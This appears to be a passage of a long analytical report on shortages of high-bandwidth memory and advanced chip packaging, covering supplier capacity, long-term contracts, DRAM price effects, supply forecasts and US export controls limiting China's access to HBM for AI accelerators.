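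Other companies take on some of the work that TSMC lacks the capacity to do. Amkor and SPIL can mount finished modules on substrates, so TSMC can concentrate on the finer step of joining dies to the interposer. TechNews also named UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, among the companies gaining orders from the shortage. Outsourcing helps most when TSMC hands over the slowest step. If that is the interposer step, an outside company has to take it over too, and it needs the same scarce tools.

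### Tools and substrates

A supplier can be short of a single type of machine, or of the people who keep it running. SK Hynix had this problem in 2025. It had bought nearly all its thermocompression bonders, which place and bond the dies in a stack, from Hanmi Semiconductor. In March it ordered some from a competitor, Hanwha Semitech. South Korean newspapers reported in April that Hanmi had withdrawn the engineers who serviced its machines at SK Hynix, planned to charge for previously free maintenance, and wanted about 28% more for new machines. In May SK Hynix placed orders of roughly 40 billion won with each company.

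No loss of HBM output became public, so the dispute is weak evidence that bonders limited supply. But it shows why memory makers want a second bonder supplier, even though testing a new machine takes engineers away from raising output on existing ones.

Substrates have even longer lead times than packaging tools. In November 2026, Kinsus agreed with Nvidia to expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Although Kinsus will use an existing campus in Taoyuan, Taiwan, it expects production to begin in the second half of 2027 and the added capacity to be in place in the third quarter of 2028, nearly two years after the agreement.

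The factor of 3.5 may overstate the growth Nvidia expects in accelerator sales, because larger packages need larger substrates, often with more layers, and Nvidia may be moving orders to Kinsus from other suppliers. The capacity is dedicated to Nvidia, so it helps other accelerator designers only if Nvidia then leaves them more of other suppliers' output.

### Why suppliers hesitate

Memory makers have lost heavily by building too much. One company's ordinary DRAM works about as well as another's, and a finished fab costs nearly as much to own idle as running. So when demand falls, every company keeps producing and the price collapses. In the last slump, in 2023, SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won and Samsung's chip division lost 14.9 trillion. SK Hynix cut its investment that year by more than half.

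That slump helped cause the present shortage. SK Hynix first announced M15X in September 2022 and planned to finish the building in early 2025, just before memory became the main limit on accelerators. It shelved the project when prices fell. Samsung likewise stopped work on P5 in early 2024 and resumed only in late 2025.

IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) argues that memory makers could expand supply faster but are still limiting it, because they have learned from earlier cycles and favour profit over volume. SK Hynix instead attributes the limited supply to slow construction and difficult technology.

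There is some evidence that both caution and construction time limit how quickly memory makers add capacity. Money is clearly not the obstacle. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate about three weeks of profit would pay for M15X. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that the company would spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026 and return 100 trillion to shareholders, though much of the money for shareholders comes from a one-off gain on its stake in another memory company. But nobody could have turned that profit into a working fab within a year, so caution in 2023 and 2024 probably explains more of the current shortage than caution now. The effects of current caution will show up in supply in 2028 and 2029.

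SK Hynix is bringing forward construction of the building shells at Yongin and at another Cheongju site, M17, but will open the clean rooms in stages and bring in tools according to demand, according to 권 and 박. This lets the company delay deciding how much capacity to equip. The shell takes the longest to build, while the tools make up most of the cost. Building the shells early saves a year or more if demand holds, and if demand weakens, an empty building costs much less than an idle fab.

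### Who takes the risk

A customer can persuade a supplier to build by agreeing to share the loss if demand falls. Suppose a new line costs $10 billion. It will earn $16 billion over its life if demand holds and $4 billion if demand falls, and *p* is the chance that demand holds. The supplier breaks even when

16*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 10

so it needs *p* to be at least 50%. Now a customer pays a deposit of $3 billion, which counts towards its purchases but stays with the supplier if the customer doesn't buy. The bad outcome becomes $7 billion instead of $4 billion, and the supplier will build at any *p* above 33%. The total risk is the same as before, but the customer now carries part of it.

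SK Hynix has signed agreements of this kind with 14 large customers, including the main cloud companies. The agreements usually run for five years and together cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Prices can move with the market within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits. The company says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, counting orders it is still negotiating. It also told investors that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply.

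Customers have committed money only for the volume in signed agreements. The rest of the "sold out" volume is still under negotiation, and customers may have inflated their requests.

Kwak Noh-jung, SK Hynix's chief executive, said in July that customers were signing contracts because they believed the shortage would last. 杨 also describes the contracts as a hedge against a later oversupply (*SK海力士CEO：2027年将迎来史上最严重存储芯片短缺，供不应求或持续至2030年后*), which suggests that the company takes that possibility seriously.

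The risk has moved quickly to buyers. In its filings, Nvidia reported $50.3 billion of supply commitments in October 2025. A year later, Shilov reported $390 billion, almost eight times as much, while data-centre sales only roughly doubled. If demand for accelerators fell, Nvidia would have to pay for parts it could not use or negotiate a release from its commitments.

That second possibility is the weak point of long contracts. A deposit covers only part of the loss, and customers would probably all ask for relief at the same time because they depend on the same AI spending. Even if a memory maker sued its largest customers during a slump and won, it might lose their future orders.

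Small buyers get less protection from contracts. Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory-module maker Team Group, said in November that his company had contracts but could not get enough volume, and had to buy the rest on the open market at 30–50% more (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

### What HBM takes from phones and PCs

Suppose HBM uses 25 of every 100 DRAM wafers the world makes. If HBM output grows by 50% in a year at the same number of bits per wafer, it will need 37.5 wafers. If new fabs raise total production from 100 wafers to 110, 72.5 are left for all other DRAM, down from 75. There would be fewer wafers for phones, PCs and ordinary servers even though total production had grown by 10%. AI servers also need a lot of ordinary DRAM, which leaves even less for consumer products.

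As a result, ordinary DRAM has become far more expensive. Herbst gives a contract price of $48 for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip in September 2026, compared with $8.70 eleven months earlier. A laptop with 16 GB of memory needs eight such chips, so the DRAM for one went from about $70 to $384. The largest PC makers probably pay less, but no discount is likely to offset the increase.

IDC has repeatedly cut its forecast for worldwide smartphone shipments in 2026. In December 2025 it expected a fall of 0.9%. By February 2026 it expected a fall of 12.9%, and by November, 16.7%. Apple reportedly reduced its component orders for the iPhone 18 Pro after raising the starting price by $100. Some manufacturers have instead kept their prices and put less memory in their phones.

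HBM accounts for only part of the lost phone sales, since ordinary servers and storage also compete for memory. Cheap phones are affected most, because memory is a large part of their cost and their buyers are least able to pay more.

### The price of HBM in 2027

HBM prices hardly moved while ordinary DRAM prices rose sharply, because memory makers usually set prices once a year for HBM and every quarter for ordinary DRAM. The 2027 HBM contracts are the first to reflect the shortage fully.

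In September, TrendForce forecast that the average price of all HBM would rise by 121% in 2027. By November, it forecast a rise of 122%, from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027 (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*).

A similar figure has circulated for HBM4 alone. Hart (2026), in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027*, credits the *Korea Economic Daily* with a forecast that the price of a 36 GB HBM4 stack will rise by 121%, from $600 to $1,300. Those prices give an increase of 117%. TrendForce had published the 121% figure three weeks earlier for HBM of all kinds, so someone has probably applied it to the wrong product. The average HBM price is rising partly because the more expensive HBM4 is replacing HBM3E, so it need not rise by the same percentage as the price of HBM4.

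The dollar amounts themselves agree well with other estimates for 2027.

| Source | Product | Price per GB | 36 GB stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | All HBM, average | $30 | $1,070 |
| TrendForce | HBM4 | $24–44 | $860–1,580 |
| *Korea Economic Daily* | HBM4 | $36 | $1,300 |
| Cantor | SK Hynix's HBM4 for Nvidia | $32 | $1,150 |
| Cantor | SK Hynix's HBM4 for AMD | $40 | $1,440 |
| Bernstein | HBM4 | $32–40 | $1,150–1,440 |

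박 (2026), in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*, reported that the American investment bank Cantor collected its prices from people in the industry at a conference in August. The prices are hearsay, but they contradicted a rumour that SK Hynix had given Nvidia a large discount, although by this account Nvidia still pays a fifth less than AMD. SK Hynix has since said that it has agreed 2027 HBM prices and volumes with its main customers, but did not disclose them.

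At $1,300 a stack, the eight stacks in a Rubin cost $10,400, up from $4,800. Nvidia is likely to pass this increase on to customers. 서울신문's *내년 엔비디아 AI 서버 가격 15% 인상… 삼전닉스 실적도 뛴다* (2026) reports that Nvidia will raise its AI server prices by more than 15% in early 2027 because of memory costs. A 15% increase on the $38,000–49,000 that Nvidia earns for a B300 would be $5,700–7,400, about enough to cover the extra $5,600.

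TrendForce's average price for 2026 also changes the estimate of what limited accelerator production in the third quarter. At $13.36 per GB, rather than the $15–18 used earlier, the same $20 billion of HBM would have been enough for about 5.1 million Rubins. If TSMC is on its way to 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of the year, the estimate for packaging also rises, from 4.2 million to 5.1 million, which would mean that memory and packaging limited production equally.

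### Which kind of memory pays better

A memory maker that wants to know what to do with its next wafer has to compare the revenue per wafer, not per gigabyte. If HBM needs three times as many wafers per gigabyte as DDR5, then

HBM revenue per wafer / DDR5 revenue per wafer = HBM price per GB / (3 × DDR5 price per GB)

| | DDR5 per GB | HBM per GB | HBM revenue per wafer, relative to DDR5 |
|---|---|---|---|
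| October 2025 | $4.35 | $15 | 1.15 |
| September 2026 | $24 | $13.36 | 0.19 |
| 2027, if DDR5 stays at $24 | $24 | $29.60 | 0.41 |

In late 2025, a wafer of HBM brought in slightly more revenue than a wafer of DDR5. A year later, it brought in about a fifth as much as a DDR5 wafer. HBM also costs more to process, so it compares even worse on profit. To match the revenue per wafer of DDR5 at $24 per GB, HBM would have to sell for $72 per GB, or nearly $2,600 for a 36 GB stack, which is twice the price expected for 2027.

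The DDR5 price used here may be too high, because Team Group's executives quoted it and the largest buyers get better terms. Even at half that price, a wafer of HBM would earn only 0.82 times as much as a wafer of DDR5 in 2027. SK Hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, expects the gap in profitability to narrow meaningfully in 2027, but he did not promise that it would close.

The companies keep making HBM because they have already signed contracts and bought the tools, and a company that skips a generation has to win Nvidia's approval again. The customers that want HBM are also among the largest buyers of server memory. HBM prices fixed for a year also give the companies some protection when the DRAM market turns down. Bernstein expects HBM shipments to grow by about 50% in 2027, according to 권 (2026), in *내년 HBM4 가격 두 배 전망⋯범용 D램·낸드는 고점*.

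Expensive DRAM gives memory makers less reason to convert more lines to HBM and a strong argument for charging more for it. An accelerator designer that wants more HBM now has to outbid the buyers of ordinary memory, including cloud companies that need it for their own servers. Much of the rise in HBM prices in 2027 is therefore a delayed effect of the DRAM shortage.

### When the shortage might end

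| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | November 2026 | DRAM prices level off around mid-2027 |
| TrendForce | September and November 2026 | HBM stays short through 2027; DRAM price rises slow to 0–5% a quarter by late 2027 |
| IDC | June 2026 | Supply stays short beyond 2027 in key segments |
| Bernstein | December 2026 | DRAM prices peak within 12 months and ease from 2028 |
| Team Group | November 2026 | Supply and demand balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest |
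| SK Hynix | October 2026 | Shortage lasts until 2030 |

These forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest, because some predict prices and others predict when supply will meet demand. Prices can stop rising while buyers still cannot get all they want. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports quarterly forecasts from TrendForce that would leave DRAM 8–31% more expensive at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Prices that high would be consistent with both Bernstein's forecast of a gentle decline in 2028 and Team Group's date for a balanced market.

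SK Hynix's forecast is the outlier. The company knows its customers' plans better than any outside analyst, but it was also trying to sell five-year contracts when it made the forecast. Kwak had gone further in July, saying he expected the shortage to peak in 2027 and last beyond 2030. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in June that he could not tell when supply would catch up, which is a weaker claim and probably a more honest one.

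No analyst in the table expects HBM to be plentiful in 2027, and the schedules for the new fabs support that view. Of these fabs, only M15X will be running at full capacity at the start of that year, and the Idaho, Tongluo and Yongin fabs will contribute little before 2028.

### The case for a glut

Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects the new fabs to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, and warns that memory booms have always ended once such supply arrived. The shortage may also be smaller than it seems, since people Cantor interviewed in August put demand growth only 5–10 percentage points above supply growth. Several fabs opening in the same year, or a modest slowdown in AI spending, could close that gap.

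High prices are already reducing demand, and phone and PC makers have cut their production plans. Bernstein reports that Chinese cloud companies are also ordering less because of American export rules, though North American companies quickly took the server memory that the Chinese companies gave up.

It is also doubtful whether cloud companies can pay the forecast prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projected in August that memory and flash storage would take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while the total grew by 50%. If the companies spent $100 in 2026 and $150 in 2027, the amount left for buildings, power, networks and logic would fall from $53 to $48, a 9% cut at the height of a construction boom. More likely they will buy less memory than TrendForce expects, or pay less for it.

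Investors seem to share these doubts. SK Hynix's shares lost just over half their value between mid-2026 and late October, despite record profits. In November, *삼성, HBM값 하락 대비 고심...'커스텀 설계'로 수익성 방어키로* (이, 2026) reported that Samsung was turning to custom HBM to protect its profits if prices fell, and had promoted the engineer who led the logic design.

The contracts and deposits should still soften a fall, and building clean rooms in stages lets SK Hynix stop expanding before it has bought most of the tools. IDC goes further and argues that memory is no longer cyclical, because AI demand builds on itself instead of following consumer seasons. People in the industry made similar arguments about smartphones and then cloud computing in earlier booms, and slumps still followed. The contracts are a better reason than IDC's theory to expect a milder cycle, but they have not yet been through a downturn.

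Ordinary DRAM would probably become plentiful, and fall in price, before HBM did. HBM would then again earn more per wafer than ordinary DRAM, giving memory makers a reason to convert more lines to HBM. Tools and customer approval would take about a year, so if a DRAM glut began in 2028, accelerator designers would have much more HBM in 2029.

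## Geographic concentration and export controls

Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, earned about 82% of global HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and they make nearly all of their HBM in South Korea. Micron earned the rest and makes its HBM mainly in Japan and Taiwan. TSMC does practically all of its CoWoS packaging in Taiwan. Since December 2024, the United States has used this concentration to keep HBM out of Chinese accelerators.

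### Between South Korea and Taiwan

TSMC makes the base die for SK Hynix's HBM4 in Taiwan and sends it to South Korea, where SK Hynix stacks DRAM on it. The finished stack then goes back to Taiwan for packaging. If South Korean production stopped, accelerator output would fall by roughly four-fifths once stocks ran out, because each accelerator needs a fixed number of stacks. A halt in Taiwan would be worse because it would remove most of the logic, nearly all the CoWoS packaging, SK Hynix's base dies and part of Micron's output.

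TSMC also makes logic wafers in Arizona, and in October 2025 Nvidia presented the first Blackwell wafer from there. Blackwell needs CoWoS-L, so these wafers still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Shipping them costs almost nothing relative to the product's price. A wafer weighs about 130 grams and holds the logic for at least 15 B300s, which Nvidia sells for more than half a million dollars together. But the Arizona fab can't by itself keep accelerators coming if Taiwan is cut off.

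Four companies do advanced packaging in the United States or plan to. The start dates come from announcements and press reports from 2024 to early 2026, and some may have changed since.

| Company | Site | Work | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Rio Rancho, New Mexico | EMIB and Foveros | 2024 |
| Amkor | Peoria, Arizona | Packaging, including for TSMC's Arizona wafers | Early 2028 |
| SK Hynix | West Lafayette, Indiana | HBM stacking | Second half of 2028 |
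| TSMC | Phoenix, Arizona | CoWoS and 3D stacking | 2028 or 2029 |

Each of these plants moves only one production step to the United States. SK Hynix will stack DRAM in Indiana, but the DRAM wafers will come from South Korea. Amkor and TSMC will be able to package Arizona logic without sending it to Taiwan, but they will still need a supply of HBM. Micron's Idaho fab, due to start in mid-2027, would be the first large American source of DRAM for HBM. Accelerators with American logic, memory and packaging are therefore unlikely in any quantity before 2029.

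### The rule of December 2024

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting sales of advanced accelerators to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still buy HBM and build their own accelerators. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the restrictions to HBM. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but companies had until 31 December to comply with the part on HBM. BIS justified the rule by saying that advanced AI needs high memory capacity and bandwidth, and that such AI is used in weapons development, cyber operations and mass surveillance.

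The rule defines HBM by a ratio instead of by name:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB per second / area in mm²

Memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre needs an export licence, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. The rule applies whether or not the memory follows the JEDEC standard. The areas in the table are approximate.

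| Memory | GB per second | Area | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 chip | 6.4 | 100 mm² | 0.06 |
| GDDR7 chip | 128 | 170 mm² | 0.8 |
| HBM2 stack | 256 | 92 mm² | 2.8 |
| HBM2E stack | 461 | 110 mm² | 4.2 |
| HBM3E stack | 1,024 | 121 mm² | 8.5 |
| HBM4 stack | 2,048 | 141 mm² | 14.5 |

The US export-control threshold falls between graphics memory and HBM2, so the controls cover every kind of HBM that matters for AI, including stacks from South Korea. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the United States claims authority over foreign-made HBM under its foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or tools. Sellers need a licence to ship the controlled memory to China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

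BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows some exports of the weakest HBM without a licence. The density must be below 3.3, and only HBM2 in the table qualifies. The exporter must come from the United States or a close ally, sell to the company that designs the finished package, and ship directly to the packaging site without a distributor. If the site belongs to a company from outside a list of trusted countries, the finished packages must return to the exporter, who counts the stacks. If the count is off by more than 1%, the exporter can't make further shipments until it has explained the discrepancy, and it must report any unresolved discrepancy to BIS within 60 days.

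HBM packaged with a processor falls under different limits. If the package's main function is processing, BIS still judges it by its computing power, both in total and relative to chip area. This makes sense because a stack in a finished package is normally impractical to remove, whereas a loose stack can go into any Chinese accelerator with a matching interface. But a slow processor with a lot of memory can pass this test. Nvidia's H20, with 96 GB of HBM and 4 TB/s of bandwidth, was legal to sell in China until April 2025.

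BIS also restricted two kinds of machine that HBM makers need. The first kind etches the holes for TSVs. The rule covers machines that etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 µm a minute and with less than 2% variation. The limits on speed and evenness target mass production, since a laboratory can make a few stacks with slower tools. The second kind removes silicon from the back of the wafer to expose the TSVs.

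### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The control on loose stacks is still in force. Most of the later changes concern finished accelerators, or which companies the rules cover.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | BIS amends the December rule and widens its definition of advanced DRAM to include dies with more than 3,000 TSVs |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence for the H20 and for other chips that match its memory or interconnect bandwidth |
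| August 2025 | Washington agrees to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue |
| September 2025 | The Affiliates Rule extends restrictions to companies that listed firms own by half or more |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year as part of trade talks with China |
| End of 2025 | Samsung and SK Hynix lose their open-ended permission to bring American tools into their Chinese fabs and get annual licences instead |
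| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider licences for the H200 and similar accelerators case by case, up to 6,500 GB/s of total memory bandwidth |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms that Chinese-owned companies need a licence for advanced accelerators wherever they are based |

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made the January 2025 changes. SK Hynix's HBM4 has more than 20,000 TSVs, so the new definition of advanced chips easily covers DRAM dies for HBM. The definition matters because BIS restricts tools for factories that make advanced chips. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed over whether the May 2026 statement closed a gap or only restated the law.

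The H20 and H200 decisions added memory bandwidth to the rules for finished accelerators, though the H200 decision also loosened those rules. The H200's bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s falls within the new limit. The United States therefore bans a Chinese company from buying six HBM stacks separately but may let it buy the same six stacks in an H200.

### What happened to the HBM market

American officials had signalled for nine months that a rule was coming, and Chinese companies bought as much as they could before the deadline. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, for about $1.4 billion. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary that argues for tighter controls, reports that Huawei and Baidu had bought another 6 million from Samsung in the preceding months.

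After the deadline, the share of HBM that Epoch AI can't attribute to the four American designers fell from 36% (about $2.65 billion) in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 15% (about $1 billion) in the first quarter of 2025. Most of that drop reflects the end of a buying rush, because Samsung's December shipments account for most of the difference. The third quarter of 2024 is a better baseline, although some stockpiling had already begun. Other buyers took roughly $1.6–1.8 billion of HBM that quarter. By the first quarter of 2025, their purchases had fallen by about 40% from that level, while the world market had grown by a third.

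Chinese purchases didn't recover later in 2025 either. By the last quarter, the unattributed share was 3%, or around $0.3 billion. Even if Epoch AI has dated Nvidia's purchases a little wrongly, that share is too small to include Chinese buying on the scale of 2024.

Epoch AI also credits the controls with moving a meaningful share of HBM to American designers. That is probably true over a year or more, but the effect can't have been immediate, because the stockpiled stacks were mostly 8-high HBM2E and Blackwell uses HBM3E. Samsung first had to move production to HBM3E and win Nvidia's approval.

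The shortage has raised prices in China. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites Reuters reports that HBM can cost several times the normal price through unofficial channels, and that Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised accelerator prices by 20–50% in September 2026. Export controls explain only part of this increase, because memory prices rose everywhere that year.

### Whether memory or logic limits China

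Huawei designs the most widely used Chinese accelerators, the Ascend series. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes their logic dies on a 7 nm-class process because export controls keep it from buying the lithography machines that TSMC uses. The current model, the Ascend 950, has two logic dies of about 400 mm².

By the usual formula, a wafer holds about 137 dies of that size. If only 20% work, a pessimistic assumption, each wafer supplies nearly 14 accelerators, and 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for 3.3 million a year. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's total capacity at 7 nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, rising to 80,000 in 2027. Phones and other products need many of those wafers, but SMIC could apparently still make more Ascend logic than Huawei has memory for.

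Huawei's design choices also suggest HBM is the scarcer part. Epoch AI's analysis of the company's roadmap describes two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same logic. The 950DT has up to 144 GB of fast memory at 4 TB/s. The 950PR has 128 GB at only 1.6 TB/s, and Epoch AI thinks this memory is closer to LPDDR than to HBM. For the 70 GB model used earlier, those bandwidths allow one user at most 57 and 23 tokens per second, compared with 114 on a B300. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill, where low bandwidth matters less. A company with plenty of HBM would have little reason to make half its accelerators this way.

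Some evidence suggests that logic supply could also limit Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to go from wafer to packaged Ascend, while TSMC needs about three for similar processes. Huawei has also relied on logic dies from TSMC. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that Huawei stockpiled 2.9 million of them, enough for about 1.45 million accelerators with two dies each. Once Huawei uses these up, SMIC has to supply all of its logic dies.

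In 2026, HBM probably limits how many accelerators Huawei can make, while SMIC's process limits how good each one is. Epoch AI expects the process limit to become a bigger problem. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Nvidia's overall lead in computing power, the product of these two ratios, therefore shrinks only from about 200 times to 100 times.

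### Huawei's memory supply

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei got about 80% of the 13 million stockpiled HBM stacks. At the start of 2026, it had enough left for about 280,000 of its older Ascend 910C chips, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out within the year. After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese HBM and whatever gets past the export controls.

Most Chinese HBM will come from CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker, which had 10% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. In February, AI Frontiers described CXMT as making HBM2 and skipping a generation to develop HBM3. By August, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*, it was making small quantities of HBM3E, which Alibaba's chip unit and the designer Cambricon were testing. Popa reported in late October that CXMT expected to begin limited production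 within two months.

CXMT is progressing quickly, but its HBM is still poor. Popa gives its yield as 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At 25%, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many wafers as SK Hynix for each good stack. One of Reuters' sources said that in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E, and that it would probably cost more than foreign HBM.

Huawei announced its own HBM in September 2025. Tom's Hardware names CXMT as the manufacturing partner. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote on 25 November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source.

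Some HBM still reaches China despite the rules, partly through the exemption for packaged memory. AI Frontiers cited SemiAnalysis as judging that this leak was contained, because the revenues of the firms involved had returned to normal, but Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* reported in November 2026 that it was continuing. Epoch AI estimates that the HBM smuggled in 2026 is enough for 80,000 units of the 950DT, but it infers this from unusual jumps in distributors' revenue and calls the result highly speculative.

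### Chinese packaging

China is in a better position in packaging. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and Epoch AI counts this experience as a national strength. But ordinary assembly is much easier than CoWoS, and TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists CoWoS-type packaging, along with HBM and advanced logic, as severely constrained.

Low packaging yields make the memory shortage worse, because the HBM stacks in a failed package are lost. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80% for earlier Ascend chips. At TSMC's 98% yield, the same amount of HBM would supply 22% more working accelerators.

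Chinese companies can still import most of the equipment. The controls cover tools for filling TSVs with copper but largely leave out bonding machines and wafer grinders. They restrict TSV etching tools from the American supplier Lam Research but not from its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of hybrid bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Those machines have many uses, so the increase is only weak evidence that Chinese firms are building up advanced packaging.

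### How many accelerators China makes

Estimates of Huawei's output differ partly because some count dies and others count accelerators.

| Source | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Ascends shipped | 805,000 | |
| Epoch AI | Ascends produced | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Bloomberg | Planned output of the 910C | About 300,000 | 600,000 |
| CFR | A deliberately generous scenario | 800,000 | 2 million |

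The Bloomberg figures come from IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, which also mentions a plan from 2025 for up to 1.6 million Ascend dies of all kinds. At two dies per accelerator, that would be 800,000 accelerators, about half of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's number matches a later *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), included a generous scenario in which Huawei made 800,000 AI accelerators in 2025, which it described as double the highest public estimates. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI now put the actual figure at about 800,000, so the scenario was less generous than it seemed. CFR's conclusion still holds, because it calculated that even if Huawei made 2 million accelerators in 2026, it would produce about 4% of Nvidia's computing power.

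Epoch AI reaches nearly the same share from a lower count. It breaks the 1.5 million chips down into 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs built with stockpiled and smuggled HBM, and 950DTs, of which 240,000 use Chinese HBM and 80,000 use smuggled HBM. Together they are equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's own output in 2026.

Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators is the estimate of what China can make on its own, and it looks high. The 950DT was due only in the fourth quarter, and Downing found no Chinese maker producing HBM in volume as of late November. AI Frontiers puts Chinese HBM output at enough for about 600,000 accelerators in 2026, based on 7 million HBM dies, eight stacks per accelerator and a 70% yield. That calculation gives 600,000 only if "dies" means whole stacks. If it means single DRAM dies in 8-high stacks, the result is about 77,000.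 Epoch AI's 240,000 accelerators, with four 8-high stacks each, would contain 7.7 million DRAM dies, so the two sources may agree on the amount of memory and differ only in how they count it.

Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. On that forecast, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028 and 3.2% as much memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text. A rough and optimistic calculation puts Huawei's 2030 output at 12–18% of Nvidia's likely 2028 output.

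### For and against controlling HBM

HBM exports are unusually easy to control, for three reasons that apply less to logic chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make 97% of HBM wafers, according to AI Frontiers, and all three are based in the United States or an allied country. Memory makers produce HBM separately from the logic, so a government can block it without blocking anything else. And because nearly all HBM goes into AI accelerators, a ban does little harm to phones, cars or household electronics.

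Critics object that a ban creates a protected market for Chinese memory makers. Chinese designers are testing CXMT's HBM3E, for example, because they have few other choices. It is slower, costs more and has a 25% yield, and hardly anyone would buy it if they could order from SK Hynix. Early orders fund the practice that raises yield. Supporters reply that China had wanted its own chip industry for decades before the rule, and that CXMT would have developed HBM anyway. Both sides are probably right. The ban has likely brought Chinese HBM forward, but on Epoch AI's numbers the benefit to Huawei stays small until at least 2028, while the loss of foreign HBM has hurt it since 2025. The case for the controls is therefore stronger for someone who cares mainly about the 2020s than for someone who cares about the 2030s.

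How fast CXMT improves depends heavily on its access to tools, and the controls on them are weak. BIS left CXMT off the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American suppliers can't sell to without a special licence. AI Frontiers attributes this to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which gets 45% of its revenue from China. The rule also exempts toolmakers in Japan, the Netherlands and some other allied countries. According to an analysis cited by AI Frontiers, CXMT already has enough equipment to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027.

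A second objection is that Chinese companies can get around the controls. They did so mostly by buying legally before the deadline. They bought 13 million stacks that way, more than 30 times Epoch AI's smuggling estimate for 2026, so giving less notice would have limited China's supply more than any amount of later enforcement. Smuggling seems very unlikely to bring Huawei close to Nvidia's output. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, it would spend over $40 billion and still reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

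Exports of finished accelerators could matter more. The 700,000 H200s that Nvidia held in stock at the end of 2025 contain 99 million GB of HBM, over four times as much as 240,000 Huawei 950DTs with 96 GB each. Supporters of sales to China argue that Chinese companies with American accelerators will buy fewer from Huawei. AI Frontiers accepts that this was part of the reasoning and says the argument only holds if Huawei stays short of HBM. So far the sales seem to have been small. Tom's Hardware quotes Jensen Huang as saying that Nvidia's share in China had dropped to zero.

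The third objection is that South Korean companies bear much of the cost of an American policy. Samsung lost a customer that had just bought $1.4 billion of memory in a month, before Nvidia had approved Samsung's best product. The shortage has since made up for the loss, because other buyers take the stacks that can't go to China, probably at a higher price. But if HBM becomes plentiful around 2029, Samsung and SK Hynix will have unsold stacks and a large market they can't sell to, and the South Korean government will have a much stronger reason to ask Washington to relax the rule.

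## What the shortages do to the growth of AI compute

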